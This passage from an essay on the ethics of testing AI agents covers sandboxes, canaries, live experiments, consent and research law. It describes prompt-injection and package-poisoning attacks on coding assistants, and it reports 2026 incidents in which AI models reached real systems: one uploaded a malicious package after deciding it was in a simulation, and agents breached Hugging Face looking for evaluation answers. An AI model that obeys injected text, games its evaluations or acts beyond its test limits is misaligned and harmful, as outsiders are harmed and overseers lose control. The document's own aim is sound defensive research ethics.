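A more realistic approach is to run a real agent with mock services, which imitate the ones it would normally use. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) did this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used invented or openly licensed records, and imitation tools for every action that could change anything. Codex still had network access, so the experiments' safety depended partly on the agent using only the imitation tools.

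If an application's code is open, researchers can also host their own copy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so with 13 Android apps in *MOBILECYBENCH*. They studied AI agents that search ordinary apps for flaws, rather than tools that attack agents, but the same containment works for both. They ran each app and its server in isolation, filled them with invented accounts and messages, and checked that every licence allowed them to modify, decompile and probe the software. One of the apps belongs to Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. An agent discovered that any other app on the phone could send the Home Assistant app a false location. The test changed a record on the researchers' own server, but on someone else's system it might have unlocked a real door.

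Testing on a self-hosted copy protects users during the test, but any flaw it uncovers also exists in other installations and can still harm their users. Zhang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported flaws and reported all of them to the maintainers, who have validated 12, patching seven and acknowledging five.

A commercial product often comes as a program that researchers can install, while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Researchers control the files and commands but cannot inspect the model or stop it from changing. Some of these programs, such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are open source, so researchers can also use the replica that Wang and colleagues expect attackers to practice on.

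The last test environment before someone else's system is the researcher's own account on a live service, such as a test mailbox with a hosted email assistant. The researcher is the victim and has therefore consented, but other customers share the service, and planted text can reach them if it is stored anywhere they or their agents can read.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reduced the risk of exposing others to injections by testing MCP servers in two steps. These servers are programs that connect agents to outside sources and tools through a common standard. The researchers first put a meaningless marker in a remote source they controlled and confirmed that the server retrieved it. They then substituted an injection for the marker inside the server program on their own machine, where nobody else could encounter it. Afterwards, they removed the marker from the remote source.

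Because of this split, the tests don't establish whether a remote service that lets a meaningless marker through would have blocked text that looks like an attack. The researchers also excluded a tool from direct testing if the test would have been irreversible, affected resources outside their control or shown attack text to other users.

### A coding assistant on a laptop

Suppose a researcher installs a commercial coding assistant on a laptop to find out whether instructions hidden in a project's files can hijack it. The assistant reads the project, runs commands and sends what it reads to a model on its developer's servers. It also installs packages, ready-made components that programmers download from a public registry. Each of these actions could cause harm outside the test.

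| Part of the setup | Harm it could carry outward | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Project files containing the attack | Other people's agents read the text and obey it | Keep the altered project off public sites |
| The laptop's files and passwords | The assistant leaks real secrets, including those of colleagues | Work in an isolated environment with fake secrets |
| Commands | The assistant damages the laptop or other machines on its network | Rebuild the environment for each run and replace malware with a harmless program |
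| The address that receives stolen data | An outside company ends up holding the data | Receive the data on the laptop |
| Packages | Strangers install a malicious package from the public registry | Serve the test packages from the laptop |
| The remote model | The developer receives whatever the assistant reads | Use only invented data |
| The open internet | A hijacked assistant acts on real systems | Allow only the connections the test needs, and monitor them |

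*EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that write and reuse their own add-ons, is a good model for handling passwords and stolen data. It ran all attack code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with the machine's own settings removed. The sandbox had a newly created home folder containing fake credential files, which the code could send only to an address on the same machine. These measures work however badly the agent behaves. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) also used a mock attacker's server and invented data. The command that sent out the data was simple and already publicly documented, so the experiment gave attackers no new technique.

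Tests involving packages need special care because anyone can install what is uploaded to a public registry. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested coding assistants on projects whose setup instructions pointed to a wrong package, an untrusted source or a version with a known flaw. They ran a package server on their own machine and uploaded nothing to PyPI, the public Python registry. To test misspelled package names, they chose names that nobody had registered, so the assistant had nothing to install. They still counted an attempt to install one as a successful attack, because a criminal who had registered the name could have run code on the machine. They also compared the host machine before and after each of these runs and rejected any that had altered it.

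In one variant, Bagmar and Saraf also offered a test package through a temporary public address to see whether assistants trust a local address more than a remote one. Their ethics statement describes the package as available only from the local machine, which doesn't fit this variant. The risk was small, since the package was harmless and a stranger would have had to find the address, but an ethics statement should mention such an exception.

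The model is the only part the researcher cannot isolate. Its developer receives the attack text and may respond, for example by suspending the researcher's account. Invented data keeps other people's information out of the test, but the test still uses a live system, so the developer's terms of service apply.

Restricting the internet connection limits the damage if the other precautions fail, but several incidents in 2026 show how easily this restriction can be missing. The attackers in these incidents were AI models themselves, but a hijacked assistant with an open connection creates the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. In another case, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had deliberately switched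 on internet access. Its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, and staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) dates the unsanctioned activity from 25 July and counts 19 instances in 122 attempts, with no known harm.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these incidents was a lack of monitoring. AISI had some monitoring, but the alarm came three days after the activity began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check. If a model unexpectedly gains internet access during a test, a classifier blocks its action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A researcher with one laptop can get some of the same protection from a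 firewall that blocks every address the test does not need.

### What a canary can show

To avoid doing damage while proving that an attack would have worked, researchers use a canary, a harmless stand-in for a secret or a malicious program. Bagmar and Saraf's canary was a package that recorded the names, but not the values, of the machine's environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords. A password's name on the list showed that the code could have read the password itself. The package sent the list only to a server on the same machine.

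In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) used fake secrets to test skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. One attack combined two legitimate skills by different authors, one that retrieves an agent's past conversations and one that posts to the workplace chat service Slack. Each run used a fresh sandbox with byte-identical copies of both skills and a stored conversation. The conversation contained an injection and a fake billing key. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the injection in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. As a control, the team also ran the same conversation without the injection.

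A second attack tried to steal a login token. The team used a fake token and set up two listeners, one as the legitimate destination and one as the attacker's. They counted a success only when the token reached the attacker's listener, which happened in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5. The token's arrival is better evidence than a transcript because it does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

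A canary, such as a planted secret, detects only the kind of harm it represents. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks by a malicious app on another app on the same phone. They planted secrets and records, watched for crashes, and wrote checks for each app's own rules, such as which program may set the phone's location. Eighty attacks succeeded, and all of them broke an app-specific rule. The planted secrets, planted records and crash monitoring detected none of them.

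A canary also has to look as dangerous to the agent as the malware it replaces. In some of Bagmar and Saraf's runs, the model Claude Opus 4.8 unpacked the canary package before installing it, found code that looked for passwords and sent them elsewhere, and refused to continue. If the package had contained nothing suspicious, the model might have installed it, and the researchers would have recorded a success for an attack that fails with real malware.

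### When a result on a copy applies to the product

A claim about a deployed product is about what can happen to its users. A test on a copy supports that claim if the copy includes every part of the product that could change the outcome.

Some copies meet this standard. A skill is a set of files, and Gandhi and colleagues tested the same files a user would install. Zhang and colleagues ran their own Home Assistant server, as Home Assistant's users do. Even then, the result depends on the rest of the user's setup. The Slack attack threatens only people who have installed both skills and, as in the test, let the agent run commands without asking.

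Copies of hosted products are usually less complete. If the copy lacks filters that the developer runs on its servers, the test will tend to overstate the danger. AISI, which can switch off such filters as a trusted testing partner, said that its test conditions did not reflect how the public gets these models. A copy without real users can understate the danger. Zhang and colleagues' automatic checks missed a flaw they already knew about, because it did its damage only when a victim opened the attacker's content and the replay had no victim.

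A safety precaution can change a test's result. Bagmar and Saraf offered coding assistants the same untrusted package from a local address and from a public one. The table shows in how many of ten runs the assistant caught the attack before installing the package.

| Assistant and model | Caught, local address | Caught, public address |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
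| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0 |

Copilot caught the attack every time when the package came from a public address, which a remote attacker would have to use. Tests on the local server alone would have made it seem almost defenceless. Bagmar and Saraf explain that a local address looks like a programmer's own test server, so an assistant has some reason to trust it.

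The same table shows that a model can perform differently in different products, so testing the model alone is not enough. With Opus 4.8 and the local address, Claude Code caught the attack in all ten runs and Copilot in only one. In a larger repeat, Copilot caught it in 9 of 30. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to the program around the model, because Claude Code pauses before it runs a command.

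Researchers sometimes have to switch off a product's protection to run a test. In one scenario, Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex unrestricted network access so that it could reach their package server, and its three models caught the attack in 1 of 30 runs. That figure measures how readily the models trust a poisoned project, not how often the attack would harm someone who keeps Codex's network restrictions on.

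Strict isolation can also prevent some tests. Gandhi and colleagues replayed their attacks against proposed fixes for 55 findings, and 47 of the fixes blocked the attack in all three trials. They could not test two others because the sandbox's network limits prevented installation, so they reported those two as "not evaluated" instead of assuming they worked.

One successful run shows that an attack is possible, but estimating how often it works takes many runs. Bagmar and Saraf calculate that 6 catches in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%. By the same formula, an attack that fails in all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 28%. Failed attacks on a copy are therefore weak evidence that a product is safe. Zhang and colleagues note that their checks can show only that an attack broke none of the rules they had written down.

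The "Friendly Fire" attack, which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published in July 2026, is a good test of how far a result on a copy can reach. As the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes, they altered a local copy of geopy, an open-source library, and asked two coding assistants to test its security. Both ran a malicious program hidden among the files. The researchers named the versions they tested:

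- Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8;
- Codex 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5.

Both were standard installations, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that each had its autonomous mode switched on, which lets the assistant approve its own commands. The attack was outside the scope of Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but Milanov and Khlaaf contacted both companies and offered to help them verify and reproduce it. In the public version of their files, they replaced the malware with a harmless program. This protects strangers, but it makes repeat tests with those files less informative, because an assistant that inspects the program and runs it may have correctly judged it to be harmless.

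The experiment firmly supports the narrow claim that an outsider could get these versions, in this mode, to run a hidden program. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models, which is some evidence that it would work more widely. They repeated it "numerous times" but gave no success rate, so the result gives little indication of how often users would be hit.

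The AI Now Institute drew much broader conclusions, including that AI agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work and that existing mitigations will fail against this attack. The experiment did not test most of those mitigations. For example, Milanov and Khlaaf argue that sandboxes are not a reliable defence, but they relied on flaws that others had reported and did not try to escape from a sandbox themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that no model update can fix the underlying weakness. But he sees the danger in the one common setup that the experiment tested, where an agent combines untrusted data, the power to run commands and a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to guard it. The broader conclusion may still be right, but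 it needs evidence from other setups.

Results on a copy also go out of date. Bagmar and Saraf collected their data in June 2026 and call it a "point-in-time snapshot", because companies update hosted models without renaming them. Cursor, one of the products they tested, chose a model automatically for each request, so they could not tell which model had produced a given result. Researchers can keep the program on the laptop at one version but not the model behind it, so they should report the dates of their tests and repeat the main ones shortly before publication.

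When a copy differs from the product in a way that could matter, the researcher should narrow the claim and state the difference. For example, a researcher might write, "In June, version 3.2 ran our test program in 7 of 10 attempts with automatic approval on. We did not test the default mode." *Blocking at the Boundary* similarly limits its claim to how agents work in general and does not claim a defect in one company's product.

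The developer can often supply the missing evidence by replaying the attack on its own systems, where it can keep customers out of the test. For the 12 flaws that maintainers validated, Zhang and colleagues no longer have to rely on tests of their own copies. If a developer doesn't reply, the researcher knows only what happened on the copy and should limit the published claim to that result.

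## Experiments on live services

A researcher who gets no reply from a developer can still try the attack on the running product. This avoids relying on a copy that may differ from the original, but it might harm people who never agreed to the test. A live experiment is a test that can affect someone without their agreement. A test on the researcher's own account is therefore live if other customers' agents can read the planted text. A test approved by the company is also live if it can affect the company's customers.

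### Owners and users

The owner of a service bears the cost of damage to it and may decide who probes it. The users have trusted the service with their mail, files or money, and the owner cannot consent on their behalf. Suppose researchers want to try an injection on a hosted email assistant:

| Test | Has the owner agreed? | Have the users agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| The company invites researchers to attack a separate copy with invented mailboxes | yes | there are none |
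| The company invites them to attack the running service | yes | no |
| A researcher emails the attack to a colleague who has volunteered | no | only the colleague |
| A researcher puts the attack on a public web page for any agent that visits | no | no |

All the tests except the one on the separate copy are live experiments. Even when a colleague volunteers to receive the email, the people whose messages are in that colleague's mailbox have not agreed to the test.

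Developers sometimes treat the use of a product as consent to whatever it does. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes an assistant that repairs bugs in GitHub projects. A project's owner starts it by tagging a bug report. Its developers told the testers that anyone who applies the tag is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers had shown that a stranger could hide instructions in a bug report that the assistant would read and the owner would not see. Someone who applies the tag agrees to a repair, but not to hidden instructions. Researchers therefore can't claim that people have accepted the risk of an experiment just because they use an agent.

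### The USENIX guidelines on live systems

The USENIX guidelines do not forbid experiments on live systems without informed consent, but under them researchers should first analyse what could go wrong for the service provider, including the cost of computing time, staff effort and corrupted data. The analysis should also cover people who are using the service for ordinary purposes.

Routine steps in an attack on an ordinary network can cause these harms. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, point out that a large scan can slow or stop a service, some techniques alter or delete records, and a working exploit can expose private data. A hijacked agent can do all of this and also send messages that nobody can take back. The passage on live systems in the USENIX guidelines mentions only providers and users,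 but the guidelines elsewhere tell researchers to consider every stakeholder, which would include the people who write to an agent's user.

Researchers should then look for ways to reduce even small risks. They should consider other methods, "even if these are more difficult to carry out", and run a smaller experiment if it would answer the question. Their paper should explain how they chose the method and why it was necessary.

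Earlier experiments of the same kind do not by themselves justify a new one. The USENIX guidelines explain that repeating an experiment brings less benefit once the result is known, while the possible harm stays the same or grows as the technology changes. They also say that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research. USENIX requires authors to consider ethics but not to follow the guidelines exactly. In practice, a research team has to make an argument that would convince someone with no stake in the project.

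### Real exposure

The main argument for live tests is that only they show real exposure. An attack harms people if a product is vulnerable, the defences around it fail in practice, and people use it in the vulnerable way. Testing a good copy of the product can show whether it is vulnerable, and sometimes whether its defences fail, but not how many companies have configured their agents dangerously or whether they would notice an attack.

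Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that artificial tests miss important differences. They studied AI agents that attack ordinary computer networks rather than other agents, but the question of realism is the same. They compared two of their attack programs, both using GPT-5, on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking exercises, and on a real university network, where each flaw earned points for its difficulty and severity.

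| Program | Cybench exercises solved | Points on the university network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the small gap on Cybench to chance, but on the network ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points. Anyone relying on the Cybench exercises alone would have badly underestimated how much ARTEMIS adds to the model.

The comparison is a good argument for realistic tests but a weaker one for live tests. The exercises lacked the size, variety and clutter of a working network, and a large enough replica could supply all three without putting anyone's files at risk. Building a replica of thousands of machines would be expensive, but USENIX asks researchers to consider methods even when they are harder. A live test is necessary only when the result depends on real people or organisations, and researchers should be able to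 explain how it does.

### Tests with the owner's permission

The university network in that study had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were accessible only from inside. Ten paid professional security testers attacked it, as did ARTEMIS and six existing AI agents. The university's disclosure policy governed the test, banning destructive or seriously disruptive actions and promising protection to those who complied. The human testers consented to screen recording.

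The researchers supervised the AI agents more closely. One member of the team watched each agent throughout and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network for trouble. Lin and colleagues report that no agent left the permitted area. The human testers found 49 distinct flaws, and the research team worked with IT staff to repair what the participants reported, so the people who bore the risk also benefited.

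Those people had not individually agreed, however. Each of the ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave system-level or administrator-level access, and after that only their restraint and the rules protected the files on those machines. The scoring also discouraged restraint. A tester who exploited a flaw earned all the points for the exploit's difficulty, while one who only confirmed the flaw had a fifth of that number deducted, so an exploit rated 5 would add 5 points or subtract 1. Running code and taking data out both counted as full exploits. This rule measures skill well, but on a network that other people depend on, it rewards testers for doing more than is needed to prove a flaw exists. One tester also did a lot of scouting from outside before receiving the machine the team used to record testers' work.

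Eykholt and colleagues ran two tests at IBM in 2025, both aimed at agents themselves. The team tested the GitHub assistant on a separate installation in an isolated pre-production environment to avoid disrupting the real service. It also had the application's code, which it says was not essential but saved time. The testers used bug reports to make the assistant run commands on its host machine, and then reached storage holding copies of other projects' code. That they found such a serious flaw without using the production service is evidence against the claim that owners have to open their live systems to get useful results.

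The second target was a feature that let customers of an AI service build and publish their own agents. The testers got it to run system commands and found that data from earlier sessions remained in storage, where later users could find it. The owner's permission is not enough on a live service, because a tester looking for leftover data may find some belonging to a customer, and the owner cannot consent for that customer. The safest way to check is to open two test accounts, leave a unique marker in one and look for it from the other.

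Owners can permit tests only of what they control. In both kinds of test, owners could set limits, supply a separate copy or stop the test, and they were ready to fix what the testers found. Researchers who test without permission have to replace each of these protections themselves.

### Tests without individual consent

An early example involving language models is HouYi, an automated prompt-injection tool that Yi Liu and colleagues tested on 36 real applications in 2023. They found 31 of them vulnerable, and ten vendors, including the maker of the note-taking service Notion, confirmed the results. The attacks revealed an application's hidden instructions or got it to do unrelated work at the vendor's expense. The harm fell mainly on the vendors, and other customers faced little risk because the researchers attacked their own sessions.

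The experiment also offers a test of the advice to scale down. If the 36 applications had been a random sample, 31 successes would put the true share of vulnerable applications between 71% and 94%, by the formula that Bagmar and Saraf used for their coding assistants. Ten successes among 12 applications would have given a range from 55% to 95%, so a third of the sample would have been enough to show that most such applications were vulnerable. But the vendors of the other 24 would have received no warning. A smaller test places less burden on owners but also informs fewer of them, so researchers have to decide whether they are measuring a problem or helping to fix it in individual products.

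HouYi is a weak precedent for similar tests on live services today. Researchers had few realistic alternatives in 2023, since AgentDojo did not appear until 2024. Many applications then could only produce text, so they had no tools for an attacker to misuse. Another demonstration that prompt injection works on commercial products would also no longer be surprising.

There was a stronger case that a 2026 experiment had to be run on live services. Many companies now publish an llms.txt file on their websites with instructions for AI agents on installing and using their products. Some of these files direct agents to software packages or web addresses that nobody owns, so anyone can register those names and put their own code there.

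*Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, in Tom's Hardware, credits the experiment to researchers at Pandex. Their own account, by the security researcher Alon Hertz, is relayed most fully in a Japanese trade report, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026). Hertz looked at about 15,000 companies, collected 8,565 llms.txt files and found more than 237 references that an outsider could take over. This step involved only reading public pages.

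Hertz then ran two more experiments, which news headlines tend to merge. In one, he gave agents running on five model setups a task that named only a vendor, and some found the vendor's documentation by themselves and installed the unregistered package. In the other, he registered some of the missing names on public registries and put a beacon there, a harmless program that reported when it was installed. The first report came within four minutes from a network that Hertz identified as belonging to a Fortune 500 company, and a report from another such company followed within an hour. According to 三村, Hertz did not break in further, leave anything running or take data, and he has not named the companies because repairs are still in progress.

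So the researchers' code did run on other companies' machines, but the evidence that those companies' AI agents installed it is less direct. A beacon reports that a machine installed a package, and a programmer following the same instructions or an automatic scanner would have triggered the same report. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models put on the public Python registry during a test. It reached 15 outside systems within about an hour, and one of them was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to examine them. Hertz's separate tests make it plausible that agents installed the researchers' code, but a report after four minutes does not prove it.

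The beacon appears to have been unnecessary. Reading the files had already shown that the references were dead, and separate tests had shown that agents would follow them. Registering the names without any code would have been enough to keep criminals from taking them. This protection mattered because the team found that a stranger had already registered a package name that agents could pick up from the documentation of Clerk, a company that provides login services. The stranger's package contained code that sent out information about the machine. Clerk corrected its documentation after a warning, and did not need to know how many companies had installed the package.

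The beacon added evidence that large companies were exposed at that moment, and it identified organisations to warn. The argument for live tests depends on real exposure of this kind, which no copy could have shown. The harm to each company was probably very small. On a strict rights-based view, however, running even harmless code on a stranger's machine wrongs its owner, and the researchers could not know in advance what sort of machine it would be. The experiment seems defensible if the team registered only a small number of names and removed the beacons once it had its answer. Leaving a beacon in place to collect a higher count would be much harder to defend.

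Collecting strangers' account data is a small change to such a test, but it makes the test indefensible whatever its purpose. In late June 2026, somebody published at least seven packages with names resembling those of well-known AI companies and tools. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* traced them to a security startup and counted about 20,000 downloads. The packages quietly collected data that identified the user's accounts for code storage, remote login and cloud services. Hertz's beacon proved an installation without collecting any of this data.

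### hackerbot-claw and the "hypocrite commits"

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public projects, including some run by Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) analysed the attacks in *hackerbot-claw* for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks. The bot mostly targeted the ordinary automation that tests proposed changes to a project, rather than AI agents. In one case it tried prompt injection on an AI code reviewer, which recognised the attack and refused.

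Counts of the compromised projects differ, even within Sharma's article, which gives both "at least 4" and "at least 6" of the seven. The individual cases explain most of the disagreement:

| Evidence that the attacker's code ran | Projects |
|---|---|
| Logs or later damage confirm it | awesome-go, Akri, Trivy |
| An unexplained delay of more than two minutes suggests it | Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent, DataDog's scanner |
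| The AI reviewer refused | ambient-code |

The remaining target was RustPython. The attacker's code certainly ran in three projects, and very probably in five in total. The total is six only if the code also ran in RustPython, and the refusal rules out seven. If "compromised" means an attacker gained control of the project itself, the only clear case is Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

The name "research agent" might have been credible if the bot had stopped after proving each flaw. On awesome-go, a popular list of programming resources, its fifth attempt ran code successfully, but it made a sixth that stole a credential that could change the project. On Trivy, it stole a more powerful credential. It posted a note telling the maintainers "You're safe now", but Sharma reports that somebody used the stolen credential to replace the public project with an empty one, delete years of releases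 and publish a suspicious add-on. The maintainers had to rebuild the project in public, and DataDog's staff spent up to nine hours on emergency repairs. None of the owners had agreed to any of this, and it wasn't needed to answer any research question.

Public projects have had a milder version of the same dispute. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the people who review changes to Linux would notice planted flaws. They used false names to submit a few "hypocrite commits", which are proposed changes that look like small repairs but would introduce security flaws. After the same research group sent more doubtful changes in April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, barred contributions from the university. Volunteers rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The Linux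 Foundation's technical board later concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every faulty change.

Wu and Lu meant to keep the flaws out of Linux, and hackerbot-claw's operator showed no comparable care, but the lack of consent was a serious problem in both cases. In the Minnesota study, the reviewers were themselves the subjects of the experiment, and Wu and Lu had to deceive them for the test to work. USENIX asks researchers who deceive participants, even mildly, to show that the deception is necessary and to explain it to them afterwards.

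Wu and Lu could have done the study less harmfully by asking a few of the project's leaders for permission and agreeing with them on a time limit, a way to block the changes and a plan for telling the reviewers. Companies do much the same when they send fake scam emails to their own staff. The individual reviewers would still not have consented beforehand, but someone responsible for the project could have considered the burden on them and refused permission.

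The same remedy would suit researchers testing whether AI reviewers on public projects follow planted instructions. Without it, the projects' volunteers have to investigate every test as a possible crime.

### Accidental live experiments

The 2026 evaluations in which AI models reached outside systems were unplanned live experiments. The models were the attackers rather than the targets. But the outsiders they reached, such as the open-source project in AISI's test, had not consented, and neither had the companies that installed Hertz's beacon.

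The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' connection to the breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. A few days before the breach, OpenAI had found and fixed an earlier problem with the same agents and resumed its work. Anthropic's case closely resembles the llms.txt experiment. According to Sophos, Claude read a document that told developers to install a nonexistent Python package, then created the package itself. Unlike in the experiment, the code was malicious and nobody had decided to run a test on the public.

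Tests should be designed so that the safety of outsiders does not depend on what the attacking model believes. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* recounts that Claude considered whether uploading the package would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year 2026 looked like part of a staged setting. When scanners installed the package, Claude took them for part of the exercise. Telling an attack tool to stay within certain limits is therefore no substitute for making those limits impossible to cross.

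Researchers also need records that let them quickly identify any outsider a test has reached, and they should stop testing after an unexplained event until they know its cause. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring and, according to one staff member, is "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Anthropic went further in October 2026, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The suspension makes some tests less realistic, but it means testers must show why a particular test needs the connection.

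USENIX advises researchers who discover afterwards that their work did harm to take responsibility, document what happened and try to repair the harm. But under its guidelines, it is unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. After the incidents of 2026, anyone who tests a capable attacking agent that has a route to the internet can foresee that it might reach outsiders, so the next such case will be much harder to excuse as an accident.

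Hackaday's *This Week In Security* complains of a double standard, since an independent researcher who had broken into other companies' systems would face "serious legal questions". Intention separates an accident from a deliberate break-in, but the harm to the people affected is the same whoever runs the test. If the standards differ, they should be stricter for a large laboratory, because it has more means of preventing that harm than a researcher working alone.

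### Conditions for a defensible live test

Researchers should first do what they can on a copy of the service, then name the fact that only a live test can establish. Sceptics will object that every live test establishes some fact that no copy could, and that researchers who want a striking result are poor judges of what they need. One way to address this objection is to ask who would act differently if they knew the result. Clerk could correct its documentation without a count of victims, but a company that had dismissed the danger as theoretical might change its mind after learning that its own network had installed the package.

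Experiments on live services should also have the owner's agreement. But this condition lets a company avoid embarrassment by refusing, which leaves its users exposed and uninformed. That objection is strong when the product has many users and the company has ignored private warnings. It can justify a small test without the owner's agreement, like HouYi's, in which researchers attack only their own sessions and the vendor bears a trivial cost, but not a test that puts users at risk.

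People who have not agreed to a test should face no more than a trivial risk from it, and the test should end at the first clear proof that the attack works. Nobody can be sure the risk is trivial, because a beacon may land on a hospital's computer, or a hijacked agent may do something that was not in the attack text. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by running the same code or text on their own machines first and by choosing an effect that would be harmless anywhere, such as a single message to their own server. If they cannot find such an effect, they should not run the test. Stopping early means they cannot estimate how often the attack works on the live service, but they can usually get an estimate by testing a copy.

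Someone with the power to stop the test should watch it from start to finish. Lin and colleagues could do this on the university network, where the attack program ran at most eight helpers at once. Constant monitoring isn't realistic for a package on a public registry, because the researcher can withdraw the package but can't stop a copy already running on someone else's machine. Such tests are defensible only if the code does one harmless thing and then exits.

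Finally, researchers should tell the people affected what happened and help to undo any damage. This conflicts with the duty to collect as little data as possible, since researchers cannot tell whom to notify if a beacon records nothing about the machine it runs on. A reasonable compromise is to keep the network address, which identifies the organisation but usually not the employee, and delete it once the organisation has replied. Some of those affected will still never hear about the test, which is a reason to choose one that would not harm them.

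## Terms of service, safe harbours and the law

A researcher can run a careful and well-justified test and still lose an account, face a lawsuit or, in some countries, be convicted of a crime. These outcomes depend on the contract the researcher agreed to, the law, and what the company has promised not to pursue, rather than on the moral questions about consent.

### Contract, law and promise

Terms of service are a contract that a researcher accepts when opening an account, and the developer usually enforces them by closing the account. The law applies even without an agreement, and a researcher who breaks it can be prosecuted or sued. A safe harbour is a promise by a company or an authority not to punish research that stays within stated rules.

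Suppose a researcher pays for an account with a hosted email assistant, fills the mailbox with invented messages and sends it a prompt injection. The developer's terms forbid this without prior approval, so the researcher has broken the contract. The test is probably still legal in the United States, because the injection reached only the researcher's own data. The developer has published a safe harbour, but it covers flaws in the company's servers, not the behaviour of its models. The developer can therefore close the account immediately, even if the test was legal.

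If the developer extended its safe harbour to cover the test, it would in effect waive its own terms of service for that test. But it could not make promises for a prosecutor, or for another company whose service the assistant uses.

### What developers' terms forbid

Developers have a good reason to forbid attacks. A researcher's attack tool produces much the same traffic as a criminal's, and criminals would also claim any exception for good intentions.

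In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and the circumvention of its safeguards. But it invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities, such as a way into another customer's account, under the rules of its bug bounty, which pays for reports. Since March 2026 it has also run a separate safety bounty, which accepts prompt injections that reliably hijack its agents but excludes general jailbreaks.

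Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids users to bypass its products' restrictions to obtain harmful output without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. A separate disclosure policy protects good-faith research into technical vulnerabilities. It is arguable how these policies apply to some attacks on agents. For example, an injection that makes an assistant send invented data to the researcher's own server produces no harmful text, but it is plainly a prompt injection. The "Friendly Fire" attack on coding assistants fell outside the disclosure policies of both companies whose assistants it targeted, so the researchers could not rely on the protection either policy promised.

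Terms of service also apply to the model that writes the attacks. PIMiner ran on one Claude model and attacked several others, so a single suspension could have cut off access to both the model it ran on and some of its targets.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. In one well-known case, the artist Reid Southen showed in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen without refunding the subscription, then did the same when Southen returned with a new account.

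A banned researcher loses much more than the subscription fee. They can't repeat the main tests shortly before publication, check whether a fix works or answer a reviewer who doubts a result. Colleagues who share an organisation's account may lose access too. Researchers can avoid the risk by attacking only open models on their own machines, but Hofer and colleagues found that such attacks may not work on a commercial model. The threat of a ban therefore discourages research on the products most people use.

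### American law on access to computers

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation one has. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and on 19 May 2022 the Justice Department revised its charging policy. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will decline cases over good-faith security research and cases that rest solely on exceeding contractual authorisation.

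The rule about contracts protects the researcher with the email assistant, and probably also someone who tries to bypass a chatbot's safeguards from an ordinary account. The rule about research matters when a test goes further. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good-faith research by its purpose, its manner and its use:

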